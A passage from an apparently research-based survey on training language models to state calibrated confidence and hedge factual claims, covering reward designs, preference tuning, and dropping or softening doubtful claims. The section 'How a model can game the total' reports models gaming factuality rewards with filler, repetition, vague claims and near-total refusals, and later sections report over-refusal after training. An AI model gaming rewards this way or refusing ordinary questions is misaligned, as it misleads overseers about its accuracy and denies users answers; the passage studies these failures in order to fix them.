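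The rewards also differ in how much weight they give to truth. Under LoVeC's printed code, a true sentence with the highest confidence score earns only 1.5 points more than a false sentence with the lowest, while raising the false sentence's score from 0 to 10 lowers the reward by 63 points. Rewards within a group of answers therefore differ mostly because of how well the confidence scores match the truth of the sentences. Under the joint reward, a true claim at 100% earns one point more than a false claim at 0%, and raising the false claim to 100% lowers the reward by one point, so truth counts as much as the full range of confidence.

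LoVeC's labels are graded, while CURE's verdicts are yes or no. LoVeC's training ran for 5,667 steps, and CURE's published settings imply about 1,000 steps per round of GRPO.

It is unclear which of these differences matters, because neither group tested the other's reward or labels. The size of the credit for truth can't be the whole explanation, since CURE's calibration-only run gave no such credit and still failed to improve the ranking. The harsh penalty for a false sentence given the top score and the graded labels seem the likelier causes. Training the same model on the same questions, once with each reward, would show whether this is right.

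### When only the whole answer has a label

CURE and LoVeC need a verdict on every claim or sentence. In mathematics, often only the final answer can be checked against a known solution, and checking each step would take a strong judge model. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to give a confidence for each step without step labels. They combined the step confidences into a single confidence in the final answer and used the reward of correctness minus squared error.

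They tried two ways of combining. Suppose that a solution has three claims, stated at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5:

> Product: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405
>
> Minimum: 0.5

The product of the claims' confidences is the right probability for the whole answer if the claims are independent and the answer is correct only when all of them are. But it doesn't identify the doubtful claim, because three claims at 0.74 also give 0.405. Errors also tend to occur together, so a model can be overconfident in each step and still look well calibrated overall. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a wrong solution has ten steps, each stated at 80% confidence. The product is 11%, which is suitably low for a wrong answer, but 80% is too high for the steps.

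With the minimum, the model has to give one step a confidence of 11% to reach the same figure, so it has a reason to identify the weakest step. The reward then provides no training signal for the model's confidence in the other steps. If the final answer in the three-claim example is wrong, lowering the 0.5 to 0.4 raises the reward, but changing a 0.9 to 0.6 or 1.0 has no effect.

The table shows the results on the same 100 competition problems that Wu and colleagues gave to the prompted models.

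| Version of Qwen3-4B | Steps correct | AUROC, steps | Brier score, steps | Final answers correct | AUROC, final answers | Brier score, final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.8% | 0.617 | 0.419 | 29.1% | 0.715 | 0.599 |
| Trained on the product | 49.7% | 0.741 | 0.305 | 38.5% | 0.883 | 0.166 |
| Trained on the minimum | 53.7% | 0.788 | 0.251 | 38.4% | 0.863 | 0.194 |

As the example suggests, the minimum gave better confidence for steps and the product for final answers. Both results for steps are impressive because training used no labels for whether individual steps were correct. But the best Brier score for steps, 0.251, only equals what a model would get by always stating its average accuracy, and the AUROC for steps was again calculated over easy and hard problems together.

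Another experiment shows how hard it is to trace an error back from the final result. Wu and colleagues trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that includes a second network, the critic, which predicts the reward from the text so far. For the final answer, the critic's predictions were better calibrated than the model's stated confidences. Within a solution, however, the critic's prediction fell when the model identified a contradiction rather than at the earlier step that caused it.

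Neither way of combining claim confidences suits a biography, which has no final answer to check. If the label were "every claim is true", forty independent claims at 95% each would have a product of 13%, and most biographies would count as wrong, since one false claim is enough. Wu and colleagues trained and tested the claim-level versions only on mathematics.

### How a model can game the total

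A model can raise its reward for true claims without improving its answer, most easily by adding true statements that nobody asked for, which Amatya and colleagues call filler claims. They studied L2RF's reward, whose main, factual part is the number of supported claims divided by one more than the total number of claims. Relevance adds at most 0.1. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained on the factual part wrote that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil, and named some famous designers. Its answer scored 0.93 on the factual part and zero on relevance.

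Amatya and colleagues found filler in 36% of the biographies from their L2RF model trained with the full reward, and the reward rose with the number of filler claims. The reward therefore favors filler, but this doesn't show that training produced it. The L2RF model was at the low end of the methods that answer at length, which had filler in 36% to 46% of biographies. Amatya and colleagues also trained it for only about a tenth of the published number of steps.

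Padding can also raise CURE's reward, since each certain but pointless fact adds 0.4. To discourage this, CURE gives the whole answer −1 if it fails a relevance check. But the judge assesses the answer as a whole, so a biography that is mostly on topic could still include a paragraph of filler. A stricter method rewards only claims that are both true and relevant, which requires accurate relevance labels. In the check by Amatya and colleagues, people agreed with 99% of the "relevant" labels but only 55% of the "irrelevant" ones. It is therefore safer to give claims labeled irrelevant no reward than to penalize them as false.

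Repetition has the same effect. One answer stated twice that a woman was a community leader, and VeriScore counted both claims as supported. A model could also list that Obama was born in Honolulu, in Hawaii and in the United States, and receive 0.4 for each. Merging claims that repeat or follow from one another before counting them guards against this.

Vague claims are easier to get right than exact ones and earn the same reward when correct. The prompt used to build CURE's training data includes an example about the Haymarket Riot of 1886 in Chicago. It assigns a confidence of 0.4 to the claim that police killed two demonstrators the day before, and 0.95 to the claim that they killed several. Under the factuality reward, the exact claim would lose 0.2 on average and the vague one would earn 0.35. Preferring "several" is sensible here because the sources disagree, but the reward favours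 the vague claim just as much when the exact number is easy to look up.

CURE instructs the model to make specific claims that keep the full detail of its reasoning. The consistency check only tests whether the claims keep that detail, so it can't detect vagueness that was already in the reasoning. It is better to test for specific details, either with a question such as "In which year?", as in Band and colleagues' reader-based reward, or with a list of exact facts that the answer should contain.

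A model can also raise its accuracy by making fewer claims. Amatya and colleagues trained a model with FAITH, which uses short answers to trivia questions as training examples. The model's biographies shrank from 274 words to about three and contained an average of 0.4 supported claims each, but their precision was the highest of all the methods, at 0.374 against 0.351 for the untrained model. The same study tested a reward called KnowRL, which gave 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Under this reward, answering has a higher expected score than declining only when the chance of being right is above two-thirds. In four training runs, the model came to decline 97% to 100% of the time. Refusals stayed at about 0.2% when training began with a round of SFT and used a lower learning rate, so the outcome depended on the training settings as well as the reward.

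Rewards usually include a term for detail to discourage overly short answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, describes a reward based on VeriScore that includes detail and relevance. L2RF's formula has a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of supported claims, but Amatya and colleagues found its weight set to zero in the released code. Even without that term, the formula slightly favours longer answers because it divides by one more than the total number of claims. At 80% accuracy, an answer with five claims earns 0.67 and one with twenty earns 0.76. In CURE, lowering ε has a similar effect.

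Whatever reward is used in training, the evaluation should report the number of true claims or the recall alongside the accuracy. If recall is measured against a target number of claims, that target has to be the same for every model compared. Amatya and colleagues measured recall this way, counting supported claims, and combined it with precision into one score. For the same answers from the L2RF model, that score fell from 0.46 to 0.35 when the target rose from 5 claims to 29.

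## Whether hedges survive preference tuning

Most methods for teaching models to state their confidence, including CURE and LoVeC, stop once the model has learned to do so. Models released to the public normally also go through preference tuning, and *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, warns that each new round of training may erode what the model learned in earlier ones. Hedges look especially vulnerable because, if raters mark down hedged answers, a reward model trained on their ratings will too, and a model tuned to score well will hedge less. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) gave the first account of this whole process. There is strong evidence that reward models penalize hedges, weaker evidence that raters do, and mixed evidence on whether tuned models hedge less.

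### Raters and judge models

Zhou and colleagues searched four collections of paired answers, in which a judge had chosen the better of each pair, and found that the judges disliked hedges but did not favour displays of certainty. Weakeners, their term for hedges, appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, so a text with a weakener lost its comparison about 53% of the time. Strengtheners, such as "I'm certain", appeared in 2.95% of rejected and 2.72% of chosen texts. In direct comparisons, judges chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones, and weakened texts 8% less often than strengthened ones.

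These differences are small and may not reflect a dislike of hedging. In the tests by Sadi and colleagues, hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, so even a rater who cared only about the facts would reject hedged answers more often.

A fairer test keeps the answer the same and changes only the wording. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) did this with Llama 3 70B as the judge, comparing answers from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. The judge favoured GPT-4o's answers 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time when those answers contained added hedges. Some penalty is reasonable, because hedging a correct answer makes it less useful, but this one cut the stronger model's share by more than half. Training on preference labels from a judge like this one probably builds in more bias against hedges than training on labels from human raters would.

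### Reward models

Zhou and colleagues then tested a reward model that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had trained on the same four collections. They had it score replies to questions about capital cities, using 30 common phrases such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengthened ones 0.82 and weakened ones −1.86. This order matches the raters' preferences, but the penalty is much clearer in the model's scores. However, this was one small model, and in later tests it did no better than chance at telling right from wrong solutions to school mathematics problems.

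Those later tests come from *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, March 2026), which covers five reward models, including the one that led RewardBench 2, a standard ranking. The researchers took right and wrong answers to questions on mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some of them. A reward model should score a plain right answer highest, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. All five scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the right answer had the hedge, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average.

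The first of these results matters more for training. If *q* is the chance that an answer is right, the average effect of adding a hedge is:

> Gain from hedging = *q* × (score of hedged right answer − score of plain right answer) + (1 − *q*) × (score of hedged wrong answer − score of plain wrong answer)

If a reward model penalized hedges only on right answers, hedging would still raise the expected reward when *q* is low. If it penalized hedges on wrong answers too, hedging would always lower the expected reward, even for a model that is sure its answer is wrong.

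Reward models can also favour high confidence when it is stated as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) appended a random confidence to two copies of the same answer, between 7 and 10 for one and between 0 and 3 for the other. A dedicated reward model and a DPO-trained model used as a reward model both favoured the copy with the high number, whether the answer was good or bad. They note that reward models' training data rarely contains such numbers. Raters therefore probably didn't teach this preference directly, and removing hedged texts from the rating data might not fix it.

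### What happens to the tuned model

Zhou and colleagues found that the original GPT-3 base model and its instruction-tuned successor used more weakeners than strengtheners, but the version that OpenAI had trained further on human preferences used more strengtheners. Llama 2's base and chat versions differed in the same way. The chat versions had gone through both SFT and preference tuning, so this comparison doesn't show which caused the change.

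Leng and colleagues separate the training stages better by comparing two pairs of models, each with one version from before preference tuning and one from after. They asked each model for a confidence score from 0 to 10. The tuned versions, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO, gave mostly high scores, while the earlier versions used more of the scale. When the researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B themselves, ordinary PPO generally improved accuracy across six datasets but raised ECE and lowered AUROC.

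A newer experiment at first found no such effect. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, using one of the five reward models that had penalized hedges. The tuned model's stated confidence, AUROC and accuracy on trivia did not change. This counts against the idea that a biased reward model always makes the tuned model overconfident. But they started from an instruction-tuned chat model, so earlier training may already have caused most of the overconfidence.

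Confidence rose only when Lamparth and colleagues corrected a different bias. Reward models often favour long answers, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for length. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens (word pieces) to 170, stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy fell from 56% to 41% on trivia but didn't change on multiple-choice questions. One plausible reason for the higher confidence is that hedges make answers longer. The strongest penalty subtracted 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, so a ten-token hedge lowered the reward by 0.8 points.

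Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because correcting one bias shifts the pressure to a related feature. They also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the bias elsewhere, since the difference appears only in what the tuned model writes. Of the 30 published bias corrections they reviewed, none was tested by measuring confidence in the tuned model's own answers.

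Later training can also change the uncertainty that a hedge is meant to express. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. It measured the probability each model gave to its own answer, not how the answer was worded. Wrong answers with at least 95% probability were 10 to 35 times as common in the tuned versions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the number of these answers rose from 38 to 596, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.018 to 0.262.

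Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the changed weights rather than to the chat layout in which the models receive messages. Their counts support this only for Mistral 7B, which kept 51% of its increase without the chat layout. Qwen3-8B kept 34% and Llama 3 8B kept 15%. This matters little to users, who always use these models with the chat layout, but it weakens the claim that training alone is responsible. The comparison also covers SFT and preference tuning together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

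The tuned models also repeat themselves, which is more worrying for faithful hedging. In ten further samples, they gave the same wrong answer for 68.4% of their highly confident errors. Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among samples, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for tuned ones. A hedge that matched the agreement among a model's samples before tuning can therefore be unfaithful afterwards, even if its wording stays the same.

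Other studies point the other way. *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025) compared versions of Llama 3 8B after SFT and after preference tuning and found no general tendency for preference tuning to cause overconfidence. However, its measure depends on how uncertainty ranks the outputs, so it would not detect an equal rise in all of a model's confidences. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites a 2023 result in which preference tuning made word probabilities less calibrated but stated percentages more calibrated. Changes in a model's probabilities are therefore an unreliable guide to changes in its stated confidence.

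Training on right-or-wrong rewards, the other common late stage, also has mixed effects on calibration. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), reasoning models trained this way, such as DeepSeek-R1, stated better-calibrated confidence than their instruction-tuned counterparts. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), the same kind of training raised a measure of Qwen3-8B's overconfidence on competition mathematics from 0.312 to 0.362.

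### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have directly tested whether hedges or confidence scores survive preference tuning. Such a test would apply ordinary preference tuning to a model already trained to hedge or score its claims, for example with LoGU or LoVeC, and compare its calibration, discrimination and number of hedges on the same questions before and after. The experiments by Leng and by Lamparth used models that could state a confidence when asked but had not first been trained to do it well. *Wired for Overconfidence* (April 2026) still described comparing checkpoints from before and after each stage of training as a natural next step.

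*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) suggests that the question has had so little attention because training improves what developers measure, and they generally don't measure calibration. It cites OpenAI's finding that instruction tuning and preference tuning hurt calibration even where accuracy improves. Most benchmarks also score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

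The closest evidence concerns refusals rather than graded confidence. *SEAT* (2025) reports that models that had learned to decline questions beyond their knowledge lost this habit after ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated facts, and gave confident, invented answers instead. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems could cut refusals of unanswerable questions by more than 80%. In both cases, training that never rewarded caution was enough to weaken it, without punishing it directly.

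A more encouraging result comes from *Think Through Uncertainty*, where the confidence that CURE taught survived a later round of GRPO that rewarded true claims, and discrimination on FactBench improved slightly. But that reward came from a fact-checker, which does not favor confident wording, and the researchers did not apply it to the words that express doubt.

### Teaching confidence last

The simplest precaution is to do the confidence training after the preference tuning. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) explains why the type of training matters too. SFT makes a model match the frequencies in its examples. If 70% of similar examples carry the label "Yes", the training loss is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 70%. Reinforcement learning keeps raising the probability of whatever gets the higher reward, even if the advantage is small, until the model is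 nearly certain. DPO widens the gap in probability between the preferred and the rejected text, regardless of how likely either one should be.

They tested this on Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, by training it on the same data with SFT, GRPO and DPO. SFT raised its average AUROC over seven tasks from 0.806 to 0.879 and lowered its ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, while GRPO and DPO made its confidence less reliable. The examples have to suit the model, however. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1% when Qwen3-4B imitated the dataset's own solutions, but rose to 94.6% when it imitated its own correct ones.

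For tasks with free-form answers, Xie and colleagues asked the model whether its answer was correct and measured the probability of "Yes". A model that writes its confidence in its text may not benefit as much, because it usually writes the most likely number instead of the probabilities behind it.

Order also matters within the confidence training. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, reinforcement learning for calibration improved the Brier score and ECE but worsened AUROC. All three were markedly better when SFT on confidence came first. Reinforcement learning can only reward confidences that the model tries, and the SFT doubled the number of different values the model tried per question. A sensible sequence is therefore preference tuning, then SFT on confidence, then a calibration reward. The developer also has to check that the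 last two stages haven't undone the benefits of the first.

### Correcting the reward model

Fein and colleagues remove the bias from the finished reward model without retraining it. They average its internal state over many hedged answers and over the same answers without hedges. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction that represents hedging. They then subtract that part of the state before the model computes its score:

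> Corrected state = state − *α* × (state · direction) × direction

The dot product gives the size of the state's component along the direction, and *α* sets how much of it to remove. With *α* = 1, the correction reduced the bias in all five models, and their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models favoured plain answers when they could tell the right answer from the wrong one, and hedged answers when they couldn't. A developer would want this behaviour rather than a preference for every hedge, which the correction could have produced.

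The same method is harder to apply to explicit confidence labels. The researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and found which label a reward model scored highest. The table gives the Spearman correlation between that label and whether the model had ranked the answers correctly.

| Reward model | Uncorrected | *α* = 0.5 | *α* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
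| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| OpenAssistant | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The full correction more than doubled the correlation for the two Qwen models and cut it by more than half for the two Llama models, where the direction apparently also carried useful information. A developer has to choose *α* for each reward model. Fein and colleagues did not train any language models with the corrected reward models, so the effect on hedging is unknown.

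Leng and colleagues did train with corrected rewards. In one version, they fine-tuned the reward model to give good answers a higher score with high confidence and bad answers a higher score with low confidence. With Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, this lowered ECE by 6.4 points compared with ordinary PPO and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. The other version leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence from the text, has the reward model score the rest, and then adjusts that score:

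> Reward = *r* + 2 × (*r* − recent average) × (*s* − 0.5)

Here *r* is the score before confidence is counted, and *s* is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. If the recent average is 0.5, an answer that scores 1 gets 1.4 with 90% confidence and 0.6 with 10%. An answer that scores 0 gets −0.4 with 90% confidence and 0.4 with 10%.

Both versions lowered ECE on the test sets, but the formula has the same flaw as the absolute-error rule, which is that the best confidence is always 0% or 100%. It also uses general quality in place of truth, so a correct but clumsy answer may score below average.

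### Keeping confidence separate from the prose

Software can cut a number out of the text before the reward model sees it, but a "probably" in the middle of a sentence is much harder to remove. A developer who wants the confidence to survive could therefore train the model to put numbers in separate tags, hide the tags during preference tuning, and turn the numbers into hedges only for display, as Liu, Caciularu and colleagues do with a second model. Hiding the tags keeps the reward model from penalizing the numbers directly, but the numbers can still become inaccurate if tuning changes what the model knows or how consistently it answers.

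*CALIBER* (2026) uses special tags of this kind and has separate rewards for their contents and for correct answers. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) has the model write a special marker when it is uncertain. This lets the developer choose how much to penalize expressions of doubt. The table gives two of the reward settings.

| Outcome | Early setting | Final setting |
|---|---|---|
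| Right, no marker | 5 | 5 |
| Right, with marker | 1 | 3.5 |
| Wrong, with marker | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, no marker | −1 | −2 |

Under the early setting, the marker raises the expected reward only if the answer has less than a 20% chance of being right. Under the final setting, the threshold is 57%, ignoring a small extra penalty for overuse. As expected, the trained models used the marker more often under the final setting. The share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 61% to 76%, but the share of right answers with one rose too, from about 16% to 36%.

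### Mixing confidence data into later training

The remaining option is to keep teaching caution while other training goes on. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of their mathematics problems with versions that lacked necessary information, and rewarded "I don't know" on these. On three sets of unanswerable questions, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct then refused 85% to 99% of the time, compared with 2% to 9% after standard training. Its accuracy on five sets of answerable mathematics problems fell by zero to seven points. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still refused almost none of the unanswerable mathematics problems.

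One of the three sets contained factual questions, so the caution carried over to a new subject. But the comparison included no answerable factual questions, and the model may have become too cautious on those. The reward also trained the model to spot defective questions, not to doubt its own answers. On a solvable problem, "I don't know" and a wrong answer both received no reward.

The recipe doesn't always work. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) added unanswerable questions when training models that search for information. Depending on the starting point, the model either refused 52.2% of the time or kept answering despite the new questions. A fixed reward of just 0.05 for every refusal led one model to refuse 99.9% of the time.

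Mixing in old material is an established way to protect earlier learning. According to *Continual Learning in Transition*, OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early preference-tuned model, by continuing some of the original pre-training during preference tuning. Leng and colleagues did something similar for confidence by adding a request for a confidence score to a quarter of their single-turn prompts. This was less effective with the ordinary reward model than with the corrected one, so the added prompts need a reward that doesn't favour high numbers.

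Developers can also limit how far preference tuning goes. Huang and colleagues cap how much DPO can widen the gap between preferred and rejected texts, and vary the cap with the model's uncertainty. With Mistral 7B, this led to 850 fewer highly confident errors than standard DPO, a 35.3% reduction. That still left about 1,560, compared with 97 for the base model.

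## Using the confidences: dropping claims, softening them and informing readers

Once each claim has a confidence, software can delete the doubtful claims before anyone reads the text, or replace them with broader ones that are more likely to be true. It can also leave the claims unchanged and show readers the confidences.

### Dropping claims below a threshold

Software can drop every claim whose confidence is below a chosen threshold, and a model then joins the rest into readable prose. In the ten-claim example used earlier for scoring, four of the five claims at 0.9 are true, as are two of the five at 0.6. A threshold of 0.8 keeps only the claims at 0.9, which raises accuracy from 60% to 80% but removes two of the six true claims. Moving the threshold trades accuracy against coverage, as CURE's accuracy–recall curve showed.

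The best threshold depends on what errors cost. Suppose a true claim is worth *u* to the reader and a false one costs *v*. Keeping a claim that is true with probability *q* gains *qu* − (1 − *q*)*v* on average. *Only Say What You Know* derives the point above which this is positive:

> Threshold = *v* ÷ (*u* + *v*)

If a false claim does as much harm as a true one does good, the confidence threshold for keeping a claim is 0.5. If a false claim does four times as much harm, the threshold is 0.8.

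This formula needs calibrated confidences. At a threshold of 0.5, all ten claims stay, for a total of 6 − 4 = 2 points. Dropping the second group would have given 4 − 1 = 3, because the claims stated at 0.6 are true only 40% of the time. The claims at 0.9 are overconfident too, but this doesn't change the score, since 80% is still above the threshold. A calibration error matters only if the stated and actual probabilities lie on opposite sides of the threshold. Each such claim lowers the expected score by (*u* + *v*) times the distance between its actual probability and the threshold. For the second group, this is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 points per claim, or 1 point for all five.

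A developer with a few hundred labelled claims can instead try several thresholds and pick one that reaches a target accuracy. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* includes a procedure for this that meets a chosen error rate with high probability. With a threshold chosen this way, an overconfident model does as well as a calibrated one if it ranks the claims equally well.

### Training a model to leave out its own doubtful claims

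In calibration-aware generation, which *Only Say What You Know* introduced in May 2026, the model does the dropping itself. It labels each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then bases its answer on the reliable steps. The researchers built the training examples as follows:

1. The model reasons and answers as usual.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step. A step counts as reliable if a large enough share of its claims has support. Cutoffs of 40% to 50% worked best.
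3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer so that its facts come only from reliable steps. It softens or omits the rest and adds nothing new.
4. The model learns from about 5,000 of these examples by SFT.

In an additional stage for smaller models, a larger trained model then guided them word by word on their own outputs. The table shows averages over five sets of long-answer questions before and after SFT.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall |
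|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% → 70.8% | 79.4% → 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% → 72.5% | 79.9% → 78.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% → 70.4% | 67.7% → 79.0% |

Declining whole questions did far worse. A version of Qwen3-14B that abstained when it was likely to be wrong scored 47% on both measures.

The paper reports only a small loss of helpful content, but its recall measure can hide losses. It divides the number of supported claims by a target number and caps the result at 100%, so an answer cut from thirty supported claims to ten still scores 100% if the target is ten. The Qwen models' answers became 56% to 63% shorter. On biographies, training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 35.8% to 48.4%, so more than half of its claims still had no support. The low cutoff may contribute, since a step can count as reliable when half of its claims are false.

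The labels accounted for only part of the gains. When the researchers trained on the rewritten answers but left the labels out of the reasoning, Qwen3-14B kept about 40% of its improvement in a score that combines accuracy and recall, and Llama kept about 60%. But the models do use the labels. Answers grew longer when the researchers changed "unreliable" to "reliable" in the reasoning, and shorter when they did the reverse. Because the cutoff is built into the training data, a developer who wants a stricter one has to retrain the model.

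### When the safest answer is no answer

A model that learns to avoid false claims may start refusing some requests. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used a form of GRPO in which a long answer earned one point only if every claim in it had support. They subtracted up to 0.2 each for bad formatting and for offering little information. After training, Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of requests for biographies, and MiMo-7B refused about 20%.

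The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, with the number of true claims calculated from the other two columns.

| Test set | Claims per answer | Share of claims that are true | True claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 |

On biographies, where the model was usually wrong, almost all the claims it dropped were false. On LongFact, it dropped six true claims and two false ones per answer. The share of biographies without a single error rose from 5% to 44%, but refusals count as error-free, so they may account for most of that rise.

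If the training reward treated refusals the same way, a bare refusal earned about 0.8. A detailed biography would earn more on average only if its chance of containing no errors were above 80%. With ten independent claims, each would have to be about 98% likely to be correct.

Wang and colleagues tried two ways to restore detail. The first rewarded the number of claims relative to the untrained model, which made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy on all three long-answer tests. The second rewarded answers that a judge found more informative than the untrained model's, and it hardly changed the number of claims.

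### Softening: a broader claim instead of none

Suppose a model writes that a painter was born in 1949. Of twenty samples, eight agree, five say 1948, four say 1947, two say 1951 and one says 1962. Only 40% of the samples support the exact year, but 85% (17 of 20) fit "born in the late 1940s". With the broader claim, the reader still learns roughly how old the painter is, which they would not if the claim were deleted.

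*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (February 2026) applies this to whole answers. The model splits its answer into claims and rates its confidence in each one. For every claim below the threshold, it writes increasingly broad versions, ending with no claim at all, and rates those too. The method keeps the most specific version above the threshold, and the model combines the results into a new text. An exact date therefore stays exact if the model is confident in it, whereas rewarding a model only for the truth of its claims can favour vagueness everywhere.

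The paper's example of a claim that needed softening is from February 2023, when Google's chatbot Bard said that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The claim would have been true without "very first". Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value after the chatbot's debut.

To compare softening with deletion, the researchers measure how much information a text retains. A claim that fits fewer people or things carries more information. Suppose one person in 100 was born in 1949 and five in 100 were born from 1945 to 1949. The exact year then carries log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits and the five-year range log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, so the broader claim keeps about 65% of the information. Across five models and two sets of questions, softening gave a better trade-off between errors and retained information than deleting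 claims, improving the area under the trade-off curve by up to 36%.

That method relies on the model's own ratings, so an overconfident model will not broaden its claims enough. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, set the breadth by measuring errors on questions with known answers:

1. The model answers each question 100 times, and GPT-4o groups the answers by meaning.
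2. Starting from the most common answer, GPT-4o adds the most similar ones step by step. If the first is 2020, it adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 is more frequent, because nearby answers are easier to cover with one natural claim.
3. GPT-4o writes a claim for each of these growing sets that fits the answers inside it and not those outside.
4. For each share of samples that a claim could cover, a statistical test checks whether the error rate on the known questions is below a chosen limit. The method uses only shares that pass.

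With high probability, the error rate on new questions of the same kind then stays below the limit. The samples needn't be calibrated, because if claims covering 60% of them are true only 40% of the time, the test rejects that level and the claims become broader. The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, not to any single claim. Broadening can't help when all 100 samples repeat the same error, because there are no other answers to include.

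On the difficult questions of SimpleQA, Llama 3 8B's broadened answers were right more often than the answers of GPT-4o, a much stronger model, which had to be exact and were right 38.2% of the time. Asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, Llama first answered Kiev, which was wrong. The next version, "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", was wrong too. Dropping "central or eastern" made the answer true, but it then gave little more information than the country.

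Sampling 100 answers per question takes a lot of compute, so Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 3,800 of the rewritten claims. The tuned model made claims from biographies more accurate, and the improvement was larger when the prompt demanded more certainty. The untuned model did not consistently follow such requests. The statistical guarantee does not carry over to the tuned model, which only imitates the tested procedure.

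### What readers do with hedges

The clearest recent evidence about readers comes from a puzzle, not from long-form writing. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, September 2026) used recordings of people directing an AI system, GPT-4.1, to rebuild a pattern from 24 similar-looking pieces. Each person could see the pattern but not the pieces, so an instruction such as "the pink piece" could describe several of them. The study's 210 participants read these exchanges and decided after each move whether to accept it or step in. The system had chosen the right piece only 36% of the time.

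Each participant saw one of five versions. The researchers' perfect hedges appeared on about half of the wrong moves and on no correct ones. The model's own hedges appeared wherever its stated probabilities were spread widely over the pieces.

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The system's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message with an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
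| The same, with perfect hedges | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with the model's own hedges | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

Acceptance of wrong moves that carried a perfect hedge fell from 59% with the description alone to 34%. When the model placed its own hedges, acceptance of the wrong moves it hedged fell from 57% to 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Acceptance of the right moves it hedged fell from 87% to 49%, though Poelitz and colleagues did not test this drop for significance. They conclude that hedges help only when accurately placed. Of the 42 moves the model hedged, 29 (69%) were wrong, hardly more than the 64% expected from random hedging.

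Weak hedges could do more harm in long answers, where most claims are true. In the recorded games, hedging whenever the model's uncertainty was above its median would have flagged 57% to 68% of wrong moves and 41% to 48% of right ones. If the same rule flagged 60% of the false claims and 45% of the true ones in a text with 90 true claims and 10 false ones, it would produce about 46 hedges, only six of them on false claims. However, readers of a biography can look up a hedged date. The participants could ask the system to explain or verify a move, but they never got a reply because the games were recordings.

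Exact detail helped participants even without a hedge, because they could compare the description with the instruction. Softening a claim removes such detail, so it may remove the reader's chance to notice an error.

### Numbers, words and long texts

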